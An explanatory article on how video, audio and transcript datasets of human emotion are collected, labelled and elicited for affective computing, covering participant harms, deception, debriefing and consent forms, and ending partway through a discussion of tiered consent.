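# Recording people's emotions for research and AI: how video, audio and transcript datasets are collected, consented to, reviewed and reused

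## What emotion recordings are and who takes part in making them

Affective computing is research and engineering on systems that recognise, interpret or imitate human emotion. *Feeling Machines* (2025), an overview of emotional AI, traces the field to Rosalind Picard's 1997 book *Affective Computing*. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (Larsen, Das and colleagues, 2026) lists current uses including detecting symptoms of anxiety and depression, monitoring drivers and analysing calls to call centres. Some people also want systems that imitate emotion, such as avatars that nod at the right moment and smile back.

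An emotion recording consists of a capture of someone's face, voice or words while something happens that might move them, and a label that names an emotion. A developer who wants software to recognise anger, for example, needs many examples of angry people, each labelled with that emotion.

Researchers call each kind of recorded signal, such as video, audio, transcript or heart rate, a modality. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (Shou, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines the recognition task as a function f: X → Y, where X is the set of signals, each a series of measurements over time, and Y is the set of possible emotion labels. Training adjusts f to minimize the average difference between its outputs and the labels in the dataset. The system therefore learns to predict the labels, which may not match what the speaker felt.

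A speaker's words, voice and face can convey different emotions. Larsen and colleagues ran three existing emotion recognition models, one each for text, sound and faces, on the same utterances from IEMOCAP, a 2008 dataset of acted conversations. All three models gave the same emotion for only 4.18% of utterances, and each gave a different one for 54%. The models came from different developers and were trained on different data, so the disagreement reflects model error as well as real conflict between words, voice and face.

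The labels are mainly either categories, which are words such as *happy*, *angry* or *sad*, or numerical scales. The scales usually measure two dimensions from the psychologist James Russell's 1980 model, valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (from calm to excited), which some papers call activation. Some studies add dominance, roughly how much in control the person feels. Larsen and colleagues favour scales because a single word hides mixed and shifting feelings. But scales place fear and anger close together, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal. *egoEMOTION* (Jammot, Braun and colleagues, 2025) used both forms. Participants rated themselves on scales, then divided 100% among eight emotions and "neutral" in steps of ten.

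### One clip, two labels

An emotion recording might show two students debating whether their country should admit a group of refugees. One has just cut the other off, and the camera stays on the woman who was interrupted for ten seconds. She smiles and, according to the transcript, says, "No, please, go on. I'm sure you have a point." Later she watches the clip and rates how she felt on scales from 1 to 5. She gives 2 for valence (how pleasant she felt) and 4 for arousal (how worked up she was). A stranger who watches the same clip rates her 4 for valence and 2 for arousal, meaning pleasant and calm.

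Her rating is a self-report label, a participant's statement of what they felt. The stranger's rating is an observer label, another person's judgement of what the participant seems to feel. The clip is invented, but the debate topic and the scales come from a real dataset, which Park, Cha and colleagues (2020) describe in *K-EmoCon, a Multimodal Sensor Dataset for Continuous Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conversations*. For every five seconds of debate, they collected ratings from the speaker, the opponent and five outside raters. They expected the ratings to differ because people hide feelings, fail to notice them, or cannot put them into words.

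In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) measured how closely speakers' ratings of their own emotions match observers' ratings. They used a coefficient that is 1 when two sets of ratings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. In MuSE, a dataset of unscripted monologues whose speakers rated themselves straight after talking, agreement was −0.039 for arousal and 0.299 for valence. In IEMOCAP, it was 0.561 and 0.781. The researchers think agreement was probably higher in IEMOCAP because its speakers rated themselves while re-watching their own recordings, much as an observer would. That is plausible, but IEMOCAP's speakers were also acting, and actors try to make feelings visible, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

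The gap also appears in software. El-Tawil and colleagues trained a speech model on observer labels from podcasts and then tested it on MuSE. For arousal, the model's agreement was 0.48 with observers but 0.029, or almost none, with the speakers' own reports. Agreement was better for valence. On the passages that mattered most to the speaker personally, the language model gpt-oss-20B reached an agreement of 0.8 with the speakers' own reports in MuSE and 0.7 in IEMOCAP, though the same model had also scored how much each passage mattered.

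Outside annotators also often disagree with people's own emotion labels in text. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in their own posts and had strangers label the same 729 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, for both human annotators and language models. Strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did slightly better than others. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer service conversations, agreement between participants and outside annotators averaged about 0.21 on a similar scale.

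K-EmoCon provides weak evidence that outside raters judge a speaker's emotions better than the speaker's conversation partner does. For 20 of its 32 participants, self-reported arousal agreed more closely with the outside raters' scores than with the debating partner's. Park and colleagues ask for further study before anyone relies on this. The comparison also favours the outside raters, because a majority vote among five people smooths out individual errors that remain in a single partner's ratings.

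Labels can also describe the film a person watched, or come from software. In *MAD*, Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026) showed film clips to 18 volunteers and kept three labels separate: what 50 outside raters thought of the clip itself, what each viewer reported feeling, and what ten observers saw in the viewer's face. In some recent datasets, software supplies the label and no person judges the clip. The word "sad" in a data file may therefore mean that the film was sad, that the viewer felt or looked sad, or that a model produced a high score for sadness, and anyone judging a dataset has to find out which.

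### Where the material comes from

Research groups record volunteers, who may or may not be paid. KAIST, a university in South Korea, found the debaters for K-EmoCon through an online student noticeboard. ETH Zurich's egoEMOTION also recruited mostly students and paid each participant 30 Swiss francs. Such studies tend to be small and closely controlled, and to have young participants. MAD's 18 volunteers were all between 23 and 25.

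Companies hire people for larger collections. Meta paid more than four thousand people to talk to each other for the dataset described in *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025). Some were professional actors, hired for scenes such as bullying or paranoia that would be rare in a studio or unkind to impose on an ordinary participant. heise online's *Actors to train AI in emotions* reports that the platform Handshake AI advertised for people with experience in acting, improvisation or sketch comedy to improvise emotional scenes in online sessions.

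The remaining source is footage that people published for other reasons. CMU-MOSEI, one of the largest datasets of its type, draws on 3,228 YouTube videos by about 1,000 speakers, according to *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026). MSP-Podcast holds 237 hours of speech by 2,172 people, cut from podcasts. This is by far the cheapest way to gather varied recordings, and it avoids the studio, the moderator and the awkwardness of being watched. But the researchers have no contact with the speakers. They can't ask them how they felt, so the labels can only come from observers or software, and they don't explain the purpose beforehand, as a consent form would.

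These categories overlap a little. Meta's project is a research dataset that outsiders can download, and a university can hire actors too. The later steps depend on whether anyone met the person on camera before recording, and on who paid whom.

The four datasets below show the spread in size and setting.

| Dataset | Year | Maker | Participants | Hours | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EmoCon | 2020 | KAIST, with Khalifa University | 32 | 2.9 | Pairs of students debating face to face across a table |
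| Seamless Interaction | 2025 | Meta | 4,284 | 4,065 | Pairs talking and playing short games at indoor sites in ten US cities |
| egoEMOTION | 2025 | ETH Zurich | 43 | over 50 | One person at a time in an ordinary office, watching film clips and doing everyday activities |
| Hume-DaiKon | 2026 | Hume AI | 1,890 (two per conversation) | 743.4 | 945 conversations between pairs on an online platform, in five languages |

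*The 2026 ACII Dyadic Conversations (DaiKon) Workshop & Challenge* (Tzirakis, Baird and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,890 participants in Hume-DaiKon, exactly twice the number of conversations. If some people took part in more than one conversation, the number of individuals is smaller than 1,890.

A dataset can contain many hours of recording but few hours of labelled emotion. Meta's annotators and participants labelled moments that add up to 4.74 hours, just over 0.1% of the Seamless Interaction total, and the participants' own labels cover only about 1.1 of those hours. K-EmoCon is more than a thousand times smaller, but it has labels from three points of view for nearly every five-second interval. Hume's own speech model produced the emotion scores in Hume-DaiKon.

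### Who does what

The participant is the person whose face, voice or words are recorded. A moderator runs the session. In K-EmoCon, the moderator was one of two experimenters, who kept time and could step in if the debate grew too heated. In egoEMOTION, the experimenter sat behind a curtain to avoid influencing people's reactions to the clips, then came out to play Jenga with them. Meta's moderators noted when each conversation began and ended, and listened for personal details that had to be removed. Hume AI's platform uses software for part of this work. It checks each newcomer's microphone and has a language model assess their answer to a short question before pairing them with a stranger.

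A research team or company decides what the recordings are for, writes the prompts and holds the files. It may do the recording itself or hire a vendor, a firm that supplies the rooms, equipment and staff and often finds the participants. Annotators, who supply the observer labels, may work for the team, company or vendor, or come from a crowdsourcing site. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and at KAIST, reviews research on people before it starts. Later users download the dataset, perhaps years afterwards, without having met anyone in it.

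In a university study, the people in most of these roles work near each other. The person who explains the consent form may also analyse the video, and a participant with a complaint knows whom to contact. In a company collection, the same roles are spread across several organisations. Meta wrote privacy instructions for its vendors, whose moderators passed them on to participants. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that production quality varied clearly between vendors. They are referring to recording quality and time-stamping, but the explanations given to participants probably varied too.

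### Why a recording raises harder questions than a survey

A researcher who runs a survey can usually delete the names and still have useful data. This is rarely possible with video, because the face and voice that identify a person are also the data. In K-EmoCon, a small study of 32 students, 11 participants took part in the debate, wore the sensors and rated their emotions, but refused to have their face and voice released.

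Measurements extracted from a video may still identify a person after the video is deleted. Hume-DaiKon, for example, includes files of facial features that its makers computed about three times a second with FaceNet, a face-recognition network that describes each face with 512 numbers. Laws differ on when measurements like these count as biometric data.

Recording speech raises a separate privacy problem because people who talk freely disclose personal details. One of Meta's prompts asks a participant to describe a time when someone criticised them unfairly, and how it made them feel. An honest answer also describes a boss, a parent or a former partner, who signed no consent form. Meta's moderators told participants to "try to express your true feelings" but also to leave out personal details, and had a long list of subjects to keep out, including health, politics and religion. These instructions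 conflict because the most emotional sentences are often the ones people would least want a stranger to have.

A label such as "Annoyed, because he stopped listening" is harmless on an anonymous questionnaire, but when it is attached to a recognisable face, with the other man in the next frame, it becomes a claim about two particular people. If an observer wrote the label, the claim may also be false, and the figures above suggest it often will be. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, for example, some participants reported feeling neutral while annotators perceived desire.

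Finally, copies of recordings can stay in use for many years. IEMOCAP's ten speakers were recorded before 2008, and in January 2026 El-Tawil and colleagues were still using the recordings to test speech and language models that did not exist when the speakers agreed to take part. If a participant changes their mind, a dataset's maker can delete its own files but not the copies other people have already downloaded.

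## Choosing how to bring out emotion, and the harm each way can do

People show little emotion in front of a camera when they have nothing to react to. To record fear, joy or anger, researchers have to cause the feeling or hire someone to act it, which they call elicitation. The method they choose limits which emotions a dataset can hold and determines what participants go through. These concerns conflict because the surest ways to get strong negative emotions from people who are not acting involve upsetting them.

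### Film clips

Film clips show every participant the same material, and an experimenter can stop them at any moment. To make MAD, Guo and colleagues chose 16 clips from 50 candidates, using ratings from 50 people. Four were happy, eight were unpleasant (angry, sad, fearful, anxious or disgusting) and four, of landscapes, were neutral. MAD's participants avoided caffeine and hard exercise for 12 hours beforehand. They then put on skin electrodes and a headset that records brain activity, and watched clips of one to seven minutes with 60 seconds' rest between clips.

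Sixteen clips of that length take 16 to 112 minutes, and the 15 rests add another 15, so the viewing lasts 31 to 127 minutes, not counting questionnaires. Guo and colleagues list time codes for 11 of the clips, which add up to 36 minutes. If the other five keep to the stated limits, the total is 56 to 86 minutes including rests, which the team spread over two days to reduce fatigue. One listed clip runs for 8 minutes 12 seconds, over the stated maximum. It is one of three sad excerpts from the disaster film *Aftershock*, and together the three take up half of the 36 minutes. It would help anyone planning such a session to add up the minutes for each emotion as well as the total.

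A different team at the University of Ottawa used less film. Guo, Francoeur and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Differentiation in Speech Emotion Recognition*, showed each of 97 students six clips, one for each of six emotions, from a pool of twelve. A neutral clip came before each emotional one to reset the student's mood. After each emotional clip, the student spoke for 30 seconds about the scene that had moved them most. The pool still includes disturbing scenes, such as a neo-Nazi killing a Black man by smashing his head on a kerb and a soldier stopping others from raping a child.

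*A Multimodal Dataset for Mixed Emotion Recognition* describes a protocol that used many very short clips in four blocks, with the same emotional tone throughout each block. Between blocks, participants did sums and took a break to clear the mood left by the previous clips.

| Protocol | Viewers | Clips per viewer | Film per viewer | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 18 | 16 | about 41 to 71 minutes | 60 seconds between clips |
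| Ottawa | 97 | 6, plus neutral clips | about 11 to 14 minutes, plus neutral clips | 2 minutes between emotional clips |
| Mixed emotion | 73 | 32 | about 11 to 16 minutes | 5 seconds between clips, 1 minute between blocks |

Film is good at bringing out emotions a spectator can have, such as sadness for a character, fright, disgust and amusement. Viewers have no part in the events, so guilt, pride or anger at someone who has wronged them is harder to bring out.

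A badly chosen clip has a label that does not match what the viewer feels. After watching a clip meant to disgust, one Ottawa student reported disgust, fear, sadness and surprise. Another clip in the pool, tagged "surprise", shows a truck hitting a woman on a bicycle, and many viewers probably feel something worse than surprise. In MAD's simpler four-label scheme, the two angry clips are labelled "fearful" and the disgusting one "sad".

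Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict one of those four labels from brain activity. Accuracy was 91% when the label described the film and 41% when it was the viewer's own report. They conclude that reactions to film are consistent while self-reports vary from person to person. But they also report that the two labels matched for 88.9% of clips, so a model that gets 91% of film labels right should match about 80% of self-reports. The figures are hard to reconcile unless the mismatches fell mainly on the clips used for testing.

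Some researchers show films in a virtual-reality headset to make them more like real experience. Mousavi and Ilanloo (2025), in *MVRS*, did this with 13 people, the youngest aged 12, to bring out relaxation, fear, stress, sadness and joy. They acknowledge that headsets can cause discomfort and sickness and that the content can cause stress. Viewers can look away from an upsetting scene on an ordinary screen, but in a headset they have to shut their eyes or take it off.

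### Stressful and unpleasant tasks

Researchers use tasks when they want a reaction to something that happens to the participant. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2014) recorded 41 young adults for *BP4D-Spontaneous*, using tasks that later collections repeated. A professional actor and director ran the session. The actor told jokes, showed a documentary about a real emergency involving a child, set off a siren without warning, had the participant improvise a silly song, and played a game that involved physical danger. The participant then held a hand in ice water for as long as possible. Next, the actor berated them and made amends, and the session ended with a foul smell. Each recording lasted one to four minutes.

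In BP4D+, the follow-up dataset used in *Context-Dependent Models for Predicting and Characterizing Facial Expressiveness* (2019), 140 people went through ten tasks that averaged 44.5 seconds, including a loud noise from behind, ice water and a smell like rotten eggs. *Knowledge-Spreader* (2022) describes a further collection with 233 people that used a sudden horn, a song and ice water. Its oldest participants were 70, an age at which a shock or severe cold carries more risk. For the physical stress test in *Self-beneficial belief updating as a coping mechanism for stress-induced negative affect*, the researchers excluded anyone with heart disease, frequent fainting, seizures or a hand injury.

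These tasks produce startle, pain and disgust that film can barely evoke, and the reactions are real even though the situations are odd. In seven of the eight BP4D tasks, participants rated the intended emotion highest. The exception was the insult, after which people reported embarrassment as well as anger. Five observers who watched silent clips recognised anger in only 55.1% of the insult recordings, the lowest rate for any task, and most often mistook it for happiness.

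The mistake arose because participants often smiled while being insulted. Raised lip corners appeared in 67.3% of the frames that coders examined from the insult, compared with 81.9% during the jokes. Tightened and pressed lips, which Zhang and colleagues count as signs of anger, were more common in the ice-water task than during the insult. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people smile to defuse an awkward moment. The task in which people were treated worst therefore produced the least recognisable recordings of its intended emotion, and a developer who labels all of those clips "angry" trains software to treat smiling as a common sign of anger.

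Stress researchers have long used another unpleasant task, the Trier Social Stress Test, which Clemens Kirschbaum and colleagues introduced in 1993. In the version used in *Smelling the romantic partner’s natural body odor*, participants had ten minutes to prepare for a mock job interview. They spoke for five minutes to two judges in white coats, then did difficult sums aloud for another five. The judges had practised keeping a neutral face and giving no feedback. In *Cognitive appraisal modulates Theta Burst Stimulation effects on stress-reactive rumination and affect*, participants counted backwards from 2081 in steps of 13, starting again after every mistake, without knowing how long the task would last.

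*Inducing stress, experiencing stress* (Wesarg-Menzel and Engert, 2026) attributes the test's power to other people judging the participant and to the participant having little control over the outcome. The test raises heart rate, anxiety and the stress hormone cortisol. The cortisol response also correlates with people's response to real stressors such as exams, which is good evidence that the test is realistic. One researcher told Wesarg-Menzel and Engert that the camera was the most uncomfortable part, so in any emotion dataset, some of what appears on a participant's face may be a reaction to the camera. In one virtual-reality study, even a control version with friendly, smiling judges caused a relatively high level of stress.

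Wesarg-Menzel and Engert wrote to almost 300 researchers who had published on the test, and 46 replied. Several said that almost all their participants showed some distress but finished without incident. In a few cases people cried, froze, felt sick or fainted, and the researchers ended the session. A nine-year-old wet themselves, and another child vomited after watching a peer take the test. People with high social anxiety reacted especially strongly. In a virtual-reality version, some participants with borderline personality disorder dissociated, feeling detached from themselves or their surroundings. These are recollections from researchers who chose to reply, so they can't be used to estimate how often such reactions happen.

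The test is also hard on the staff. One professor who had often served as a judge while a student never got used to it. Another student assistant took pride in provoking strong reactions and described the most intense ones to the team, and her colleagues came to hope for them too. The same could easily happen in an emotion recording project, where a crying participant makes a good recording and staff who want tears have a reason to continue when they should stop.

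### Deception and debriefing

Both BP4D and the Trier test depend on withholding some information from participants. Zhang and colleagues obtained consent and explained the general procedure but gave no details of the tasks, since a siren that people expect does not startle them. Researchers using the Trier test often go further and tell participants things that are false. In *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, participants faced a camera that was not recording and learned this afterwards. In *Physiological responses to low-force work and psychosocial stress*, a study of women with chronic shoulder and neck pain, the experimenter added stress by falsely telling each woman that the session was being filmed and that the judges were trained in observing behaviour.

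Deception also reduces the usable data, because some people don't believe it. In *Self-beneficial belief updating*, the researchers dropped 5 of their 96 recruits for not believing the cover story and excluded psychology students, who may have come across such stories before. Wesarg-Menzel and Engert describe student judges who hid from participants on campus so that nobody would recognise them as fellow students.

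A debriefing is a conversation afterwards in which researchers explain what they concealed and why. For the Trier test, Wesarg-Menzel and Engert recommend telling participants that the interview was a mock one, that the judges were playing a role and, if true, that no video exists. They also suggest offering participants a chance to meet the judges.

Researchers building an emotion dataset need the video, so they cannot tell participants afterwards that none exists. A participant whom an actor has just insulted learns at the debriefing that their reaction was recorded and that strangers may study it. They agreed to be filmed before they knew about the insult, so researchers who conceal a task like this should ask for consent again afterwards and delete the recording if the participant refuses.

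In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person operates an interviewer or assistant that participants believe is automatic. This lets developers record how people talk to a system before building it. However, participants may confide things they would not tell a stranger. They learn at the debriefing that a stranger heard them, so they too need a second chance to refuse.

There is little evidence on lasting distress. The Trier researchers say that most strong reactions passed once the task stopped, but a researcher who sees participants only that day cannot know how they feel in the following weeks. Wesarg-Menzel and Engert report that a student who had served as a judge met a former participant in a seminar two years later. The participant felt uneasy whenever she saw or heard the former judge, without knowing why, until the two worked out where they had met. The unease went away as they got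 to know each other. This case shows that a participant may not connect a lingering reaction with the study that caused it, though a single case cannot show how common such reactions are.

### Prompted conversation

Conversation can bring out emotions that people cause in each other, such as warmth, irritation, embarrassment and boredom. K-EmoCon used debates. For Seamless Interaction, Agrawal and colleagues divided each one-hour session into usually 10 to 20 conversations of two to ten minutes each. They chose the topics using a psychological theory that describes how people treat each other by how far they assert themselves (agency) and how far they seek closeness (communion). These two axes give eight stances, such as confident, timid, friendly and arrogant, and the scripts covered all eight evenly.

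Pairs of untrained people got the gentler prompts. One person in each pair received a topic that suggested a stance, and the other behaved however felt natural. The team wrote topics that an average person could answer and that let participants steer towards something more comfortable, and later used a language model to write more. Participants with nothing more to say could ask the moderator to move on.

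Agrawal and colleagues compared the transcripts with other kinds of English and found that the simplicity of the sentences and the amount of repetition were typical of everyday talk. The emotional range is limited, though, since people standing in a studio with a stranger seldom become openly hostile. Recruiting pairs who already know each other helps. Such pairs supplied about half of the untrained part, and about 6% of them were romantic partners. But with these pairs, the prompt about unfair criticism is awkward if the critic is standing opposite, and any quarrel that follows can continue at home.

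### Acting and improvisation

Agrawal and colleagues had trained actors perform behaviour that comfortable prompts rarely produce or that would be unkind to provoke for real. This included bullying, paranoia and tactics specific to certain situations, such as competitive negotiation.

The two parts of the dataset differ in more than subject.

| | Untrained participants ("naturalistic") | Actors ("improvised") |
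|---|---|---|
| Hours | 2,745 | 1,320 |
| People | 3,525 | 1,011 |
| Prompts | 675 | 845 |
| What a prompt contains | A topic for one person | A role, manner and emotion for one or both |
| Most sessions per person | 10 | 30 |

In one improvised scene, a humble citizen raises concerns about a zoning law with a city council member who is decisive and sure of their position. Each player knows the other's manner is part of the role, so neither has to take it personally.

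This division protects untrained people well, but not completely. Most improvised sessions paired two actors, but a minority paired an actor with a non-actor. The non-actor has less practice at treating an attack as part of a scene, so a careful team would keep hostile roles out of these pairs. Actors can be harmed too. They drew on their own experiences for the scenes, and someone who took part in 30 sessions could play as many as 600 scenes.

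Acted emotion also has limits as data. *EmotionTalk* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded 19 professional actors in Chinese dialogues about friendship, family, work and care. The actors worked from scripts but could depart from them, and each dialogue was kept to about two minutes because performers cannot sustain one emotion for long. When annotators listened to the audio alone, they labelled 48.7% of the utterances neutral and only 3.4% fearful. With sound and picture together, they labelled 34.3% neutral and 2.0% fearful. Hiring actors does not guarantee a balanced dataset, and a team that needs examples of fear has to write many more frightening scenes than it expects to use.

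Stricter direction can fix the balance but also remove ambiguous expressions. For *InCarEmo*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 25 participants to perform conversations between a driver and a passenger, mostly from scripts that a language model wrote. The researchers re-recorded any clip in which the emotion on screen did not match the intended label. Their three annotators then agreed very closely (0.87 out of 1), partly because the retakes had removed the expressions that people disagree about. Software trained on such clips will probably do worse with drivers who hide their irritation or feel two things at once.

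### Cars, offices and other everyday settings

In everyday settings, researchers don't have to provoke emotions because they arise naturally, but safety limits how far researchers can use such settings. InCarEmo was recorded in real cars with real lighting, but the cars were parked, since an actor playing an angry driver should not be driving. Parking removed the traffic that makes drivers angry, so the emotion was not real. Participants also acted out the drivers' states in the 500 clips of fatigue and distraction. egoEMOTION goes a little further towards daily life by recording ordinary activities in an office, though the participants still knew they were in a study.

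Recording real work, such as a team meeting or a complaints desk, would capture emotions with real causes and consequences. But researchers would lose most of their control, because they could not stop a customer's abuse the way they can stop a film or an ice-water test. Employees whose manager has approved the cameras may not feel free to refuse, and a video of someone losing their temper could harm their career. Customers and colleagues may also be recorded without having consented. Using published footage avoids the recording session, but the people in it may not have consented either.

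### Safeguards and their limits

The safeguards that researchers recommend for stressful sessions are based mainly on experience. Wesarg-Menzel and Engert collected advice from colleagues, but such advice cannot show how much harm each measure prevents.

They recommend screening out people with severe social anxiety, a history of trauma or a condition that involves dissociation. *The Trier Social Stress Test*, an interview study of how people experience the test, excluded men with high scores for chronic stress or psychological distress, as well as those who were ill, took medication or drank more than two glasses of alcohol a day. The 18 men who took part were aged 18 to 24. Screening makes a session safer, but it fills a dataset with healthy young people, and a good safety record among them is weak evidence that the test is safe for everyone else. Screening also misses private history.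 In one study of autistic children, researchers replaced the interview speech with a description of an ideal birthday party to make the task easier. Some children found it harder because nobody had come to their own parties.

Warnings work better for some methods than for others. Researchers can tell people that a film shows killing or sexual violence, and let them skip it, without weakening its effect much. A specific warning would spoil the effect of a siren, an insult or a fake panel, so researchers can at most warn participants that some tasks will be unpleasant.

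Every participant should be able to stop without penalty, but the design of a session can make this hard. Trier judges learn to wait through silences and then prompt the speaker to continue, repeatedly if necessary, and a person too distressed to speak looks much like one who has run out of ideas. In BP4D, the person who delivered the insults also ran the session, so participants who wanted to leave had to tell the person insulting them. It is better to have someone outside the scene who watches for trouble and can end the session. Wesarg-Menzel and Engert advise teams to agree beforehand on what ends a session, such as fainting, severe distress or dissociation. After a pause, the session should resume only if the participant explicitly agrees.

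Recovery time needs as much planning as the task. In one study, someone fainted during a blood test and hit their head on a heater, so participants may need somewhere to lie down and a room without hazards. Many teams fill the rest period with questionnaires, but questions about relationships or support can be stressful. Staff should also ask participants how their day has gone before starting the task. One researcher found very high cortisol levels in a pair of twins before the test, and later learned that they had been in a car accident an hour earlier.

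Referral is for participants who are still distressed after a rest and a debriefing. In the virtual-reality test, trained staff watched for dissociation in participants with borderline personality disorder, and medical staff took over when it happened. An engineering group that shows students violent films may have nobody with that training, so it needs a named clinician or counselling service that has agreed in advance to see participants, including those who get in touch weeks later.

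## What participants agree to: consent forms, separate choices and withdrawal

Before a session starts, researchers explain it and ask the participant to agree, usually by signing a form. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) divides informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Participants must know enough about the study to decide, understand what the researchers told them, and decide without coercion or undue influence. The paper is about photographs of people, but the same requirements apply to emotion recordings. Giving enough information is especially hard because a session lasts an hour or two and the recording may circulate for decades.

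Some consent forms contain little detail about what will happen to the recordings. UC San Diego's *Consent to Participate in Research* (2024) is a single page for a 15-minute study in which two people interact while researchers record their video, audio and physiological responses. Participants learn that the aim is to create a new database of people interacting in daily life, and that they will get a $10 gift card. They sign once. The page doesn't cover who will receive the database, how long it will be kept or whether anyone will train software on it. The researcher also signs to confirm that they explained the study fully and checked the participant's understanding, so participants may hear much more than the page contains. But they take home only the page, which would be little help if they wondered five years later what they had agreed to.

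### Eight decisions in one signature

Consent to an emotion recording involves at least eight decisions, and a person may agree to some uses and refuse others. The student who smiled when her opponent cut her off in the refugee debate might let other universities study the clip but not let a company use it or a journal print her face. A team could ask her about each decision in plain words, as in these invented examples.

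| Decision | A question that covers only this |
|---|---|
| Being recorded | May we film you and record your voice during the debate? |
| Release of identifiable footage | May people outside our team watch the video, in which others could recognise you? |
| Reuse by other researchers | May other researchers use it to study questions different from ours? |
| Commercial use | May companies use it to make products they sell? |
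| Training of AI models | May people use it to train software that judges how someone feels? |
| Imitation | May people use it to make software copy your face or voice? |
| Outside AI services | May we send the sound to this company, whose software will type out what you said? It keeps the file for 30 days. |
| Stills in papers | May we print a picture of you from the video, with the name of an emotion under it? |

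Some institutions already ask for separate consent to recording. Researchers who use Roane State's *Recorded Media Addendum to Informed Consent Form* collect one signature for the study and another for the recording, and must state whether people can take part without being recorded. For a video dataset, they usually can't, and the form should make that clear.

University forms deal mostly with who will see or hear a recording. UC San Diego's *Audiotape Recording Release Consent Form* has six lines for the participant to initial, covering study by the research team, scientific publications, meetings of scientists, classrooms, public talks to non-scientists, and television and radio. California State University Channel Islands uses nearly the same list for video and adds posting on a website or social media. At Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, a participant can initial any of four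 uses. Other universities could copy its rule that researchers destroy the recordings at the end of the study if the participant refuses all four.

These lines all concern playing recordings to an audience, and none covers giving the files to another laboratory, training software on them or copying a voice. A team that borrowed one of these templates for an emotion dataset could collect participants' initials for television broadcasts it will never make without asking about the uses it plans. San Francisco State University tells researchers to list only the uses they intend, which would remove the television line but not add the missing ones. The forms from UC San Diego and Channel Islands also promise not to identify participants by name, but this protects people less than it may seem to because their faces and voices remain in the recordings.

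A consent form needs a separate line for printing a participant's image in a paper, because a published image can't be withdrawn. Augustana University's *Audio/Video Release Form* (2016) lets people change their minds later, except about photos already in books or journals. Emotion papers may also print a label under the face. In *MMME*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) recorded 75 people trying to keep a straight face through 42 short videos, then searched the footage for micro-expressions, involuntary movements that last half a second or less. All 75 gave written consent and also agreed to "the use of their likeness". Ma and colleagues do not define this phrase, which could mean a photograph in the paper or the release of every recording. They name criminal investigation as one application of the research, and someone who is happy to appear in a figure may not want to help police read suspects'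 faces.

Kyutai, a non-profit AI lab in Paris, collects voice recordings from volunteers to improve its text-to-speech software, and asks separately for permission to train on a recording and to publish it. Under its *Unmute Voice Donation Project Privacy Policy*, volunteers can let the lab train models on their recording and offer those models to the public, let it publish the recording in an open dataset, or both. They must accept at least one of these uses. A published recording comes with an embedding, a list of numbers that captures what is distinctive about a voice.

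Kyutai is unusually direct in warning volunteers that people who download the dataset may copy a volunteer's voice and make it "say things that you never said". It adds that it will have very limited means to enforce its rules against misuse, and advises anyone who objects to refuse both training and public release. Volunteers therefore cannot help to train the software and rule out imitation, because the software is designed to reproduce voices. Software that recognises emotion does not need to reproduce anyone, so the maker of an emotion dataset could allow training but forbid imitation. Because the same recordings can be used for both, the maker would have to include this restriction in both the consent form and the terms for users.

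Participants can agree to commercial use by signing a broadly worded release that never asks them about it. For example, the recording release from UC Davis (2020) has people irrevocably assign to the university all their rights in the recording, for distribution in any medium "now existing or later created". A university has good reason to want these terms when it makes a broadcast.

Such a release settles who owns the recording, but not whether the person in it accepts the analysis of their face or voice. Andrews and colleagues criticise dataset makers for treating a Creative Commons licence, which lifts some copyright restrictions on a photograph, as consent from the people pictured. The organisation holding a recording can also change. Kyutai lists any organisation that takes over its activities among the possible recipients, so a company could later hold a voice recording that was given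 to a non-profit.

The closest existing consent wording for outside AI services covers older tools. Under a Berkeley Lab template (2023), researchers who collect data through Survey Monkey, Mechanical Turk or similar services tell participants whether the service will keep any data after the study. The same question applies when a team uploads a debate to get a transcript or emotion scores, because the provider has a copy of the participants' voices. A useful form would state who the provider is, what it receives, how long it keeps the files and whether it may train AI models on them.

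### Specific, broad, tiered and dynamic consent

Specific consent covers one study with a stated purpose. It is the easiest kind to understand, and participants can hold researchers to it. However, the team has to find everyone again and ask for consent to each new use. That might be possible for IEMOCAP's ten speakers but hardly for the thousands in Seamless Interaction.

Broad consent covers future research described only in general terms. The argument for it is that nobody can list every use in advance. IEMOCAP's speakers, for example, could not have agreed specifically to tests of today's language models. Requiring consent to each specific use might also push researchers towards internet videos, whose speakers haven't consented to research. The main objection is that people can't weigh a risk they have never heard of. Someone who agrees to "future research" on their facial expressions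 may expect psychologists to study the clips, then find that a company has used them to build software that scores job applicants.

Broad consent is easier to defend when it comes with firm limits on use. Sony AI's FHIBE is a set of photographs for testing whether image software works equally well for different groups of people. Participants agreed that both companies and universities could use their photographs. But under Sony's terms, described in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), users may not train AI on the photographs, except to detect or reduce bias. They also may not try to identify anyone, infer traits such as ethnicity or political opinion, or use the set to evaluate emotion recognition.

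Andrews and colleagues recommend setting such limits before collection starts, in a purpose statement that gives the reason for the dataset, its permitted uses and its intended users. They suggest that other researchers review the statement. A team that writes its documentation afterwards can adjust the purpose to fit whatever it has collected.

Tiered consent lets people take part while refusing some uses of their recordings, as with Kyutai's two choices or UC San Diego's six lines. But eight yes-or-no questions allow 256 combinations of answers, and the team has to keep each person's answers attached to every file derived from their recording, including cropped faces and transcripts. A long list of choices can also make a form harder to understand. Chapman University (2025) requires consent forms to help people see why they might or might not want to take part, and not just list isolated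 facts. For a small emotion dataset, it seems sensible to ask separately about public release, commercial use, imitation and stills, where people are likely to differ, and to explain the rest as conditions of taking part.

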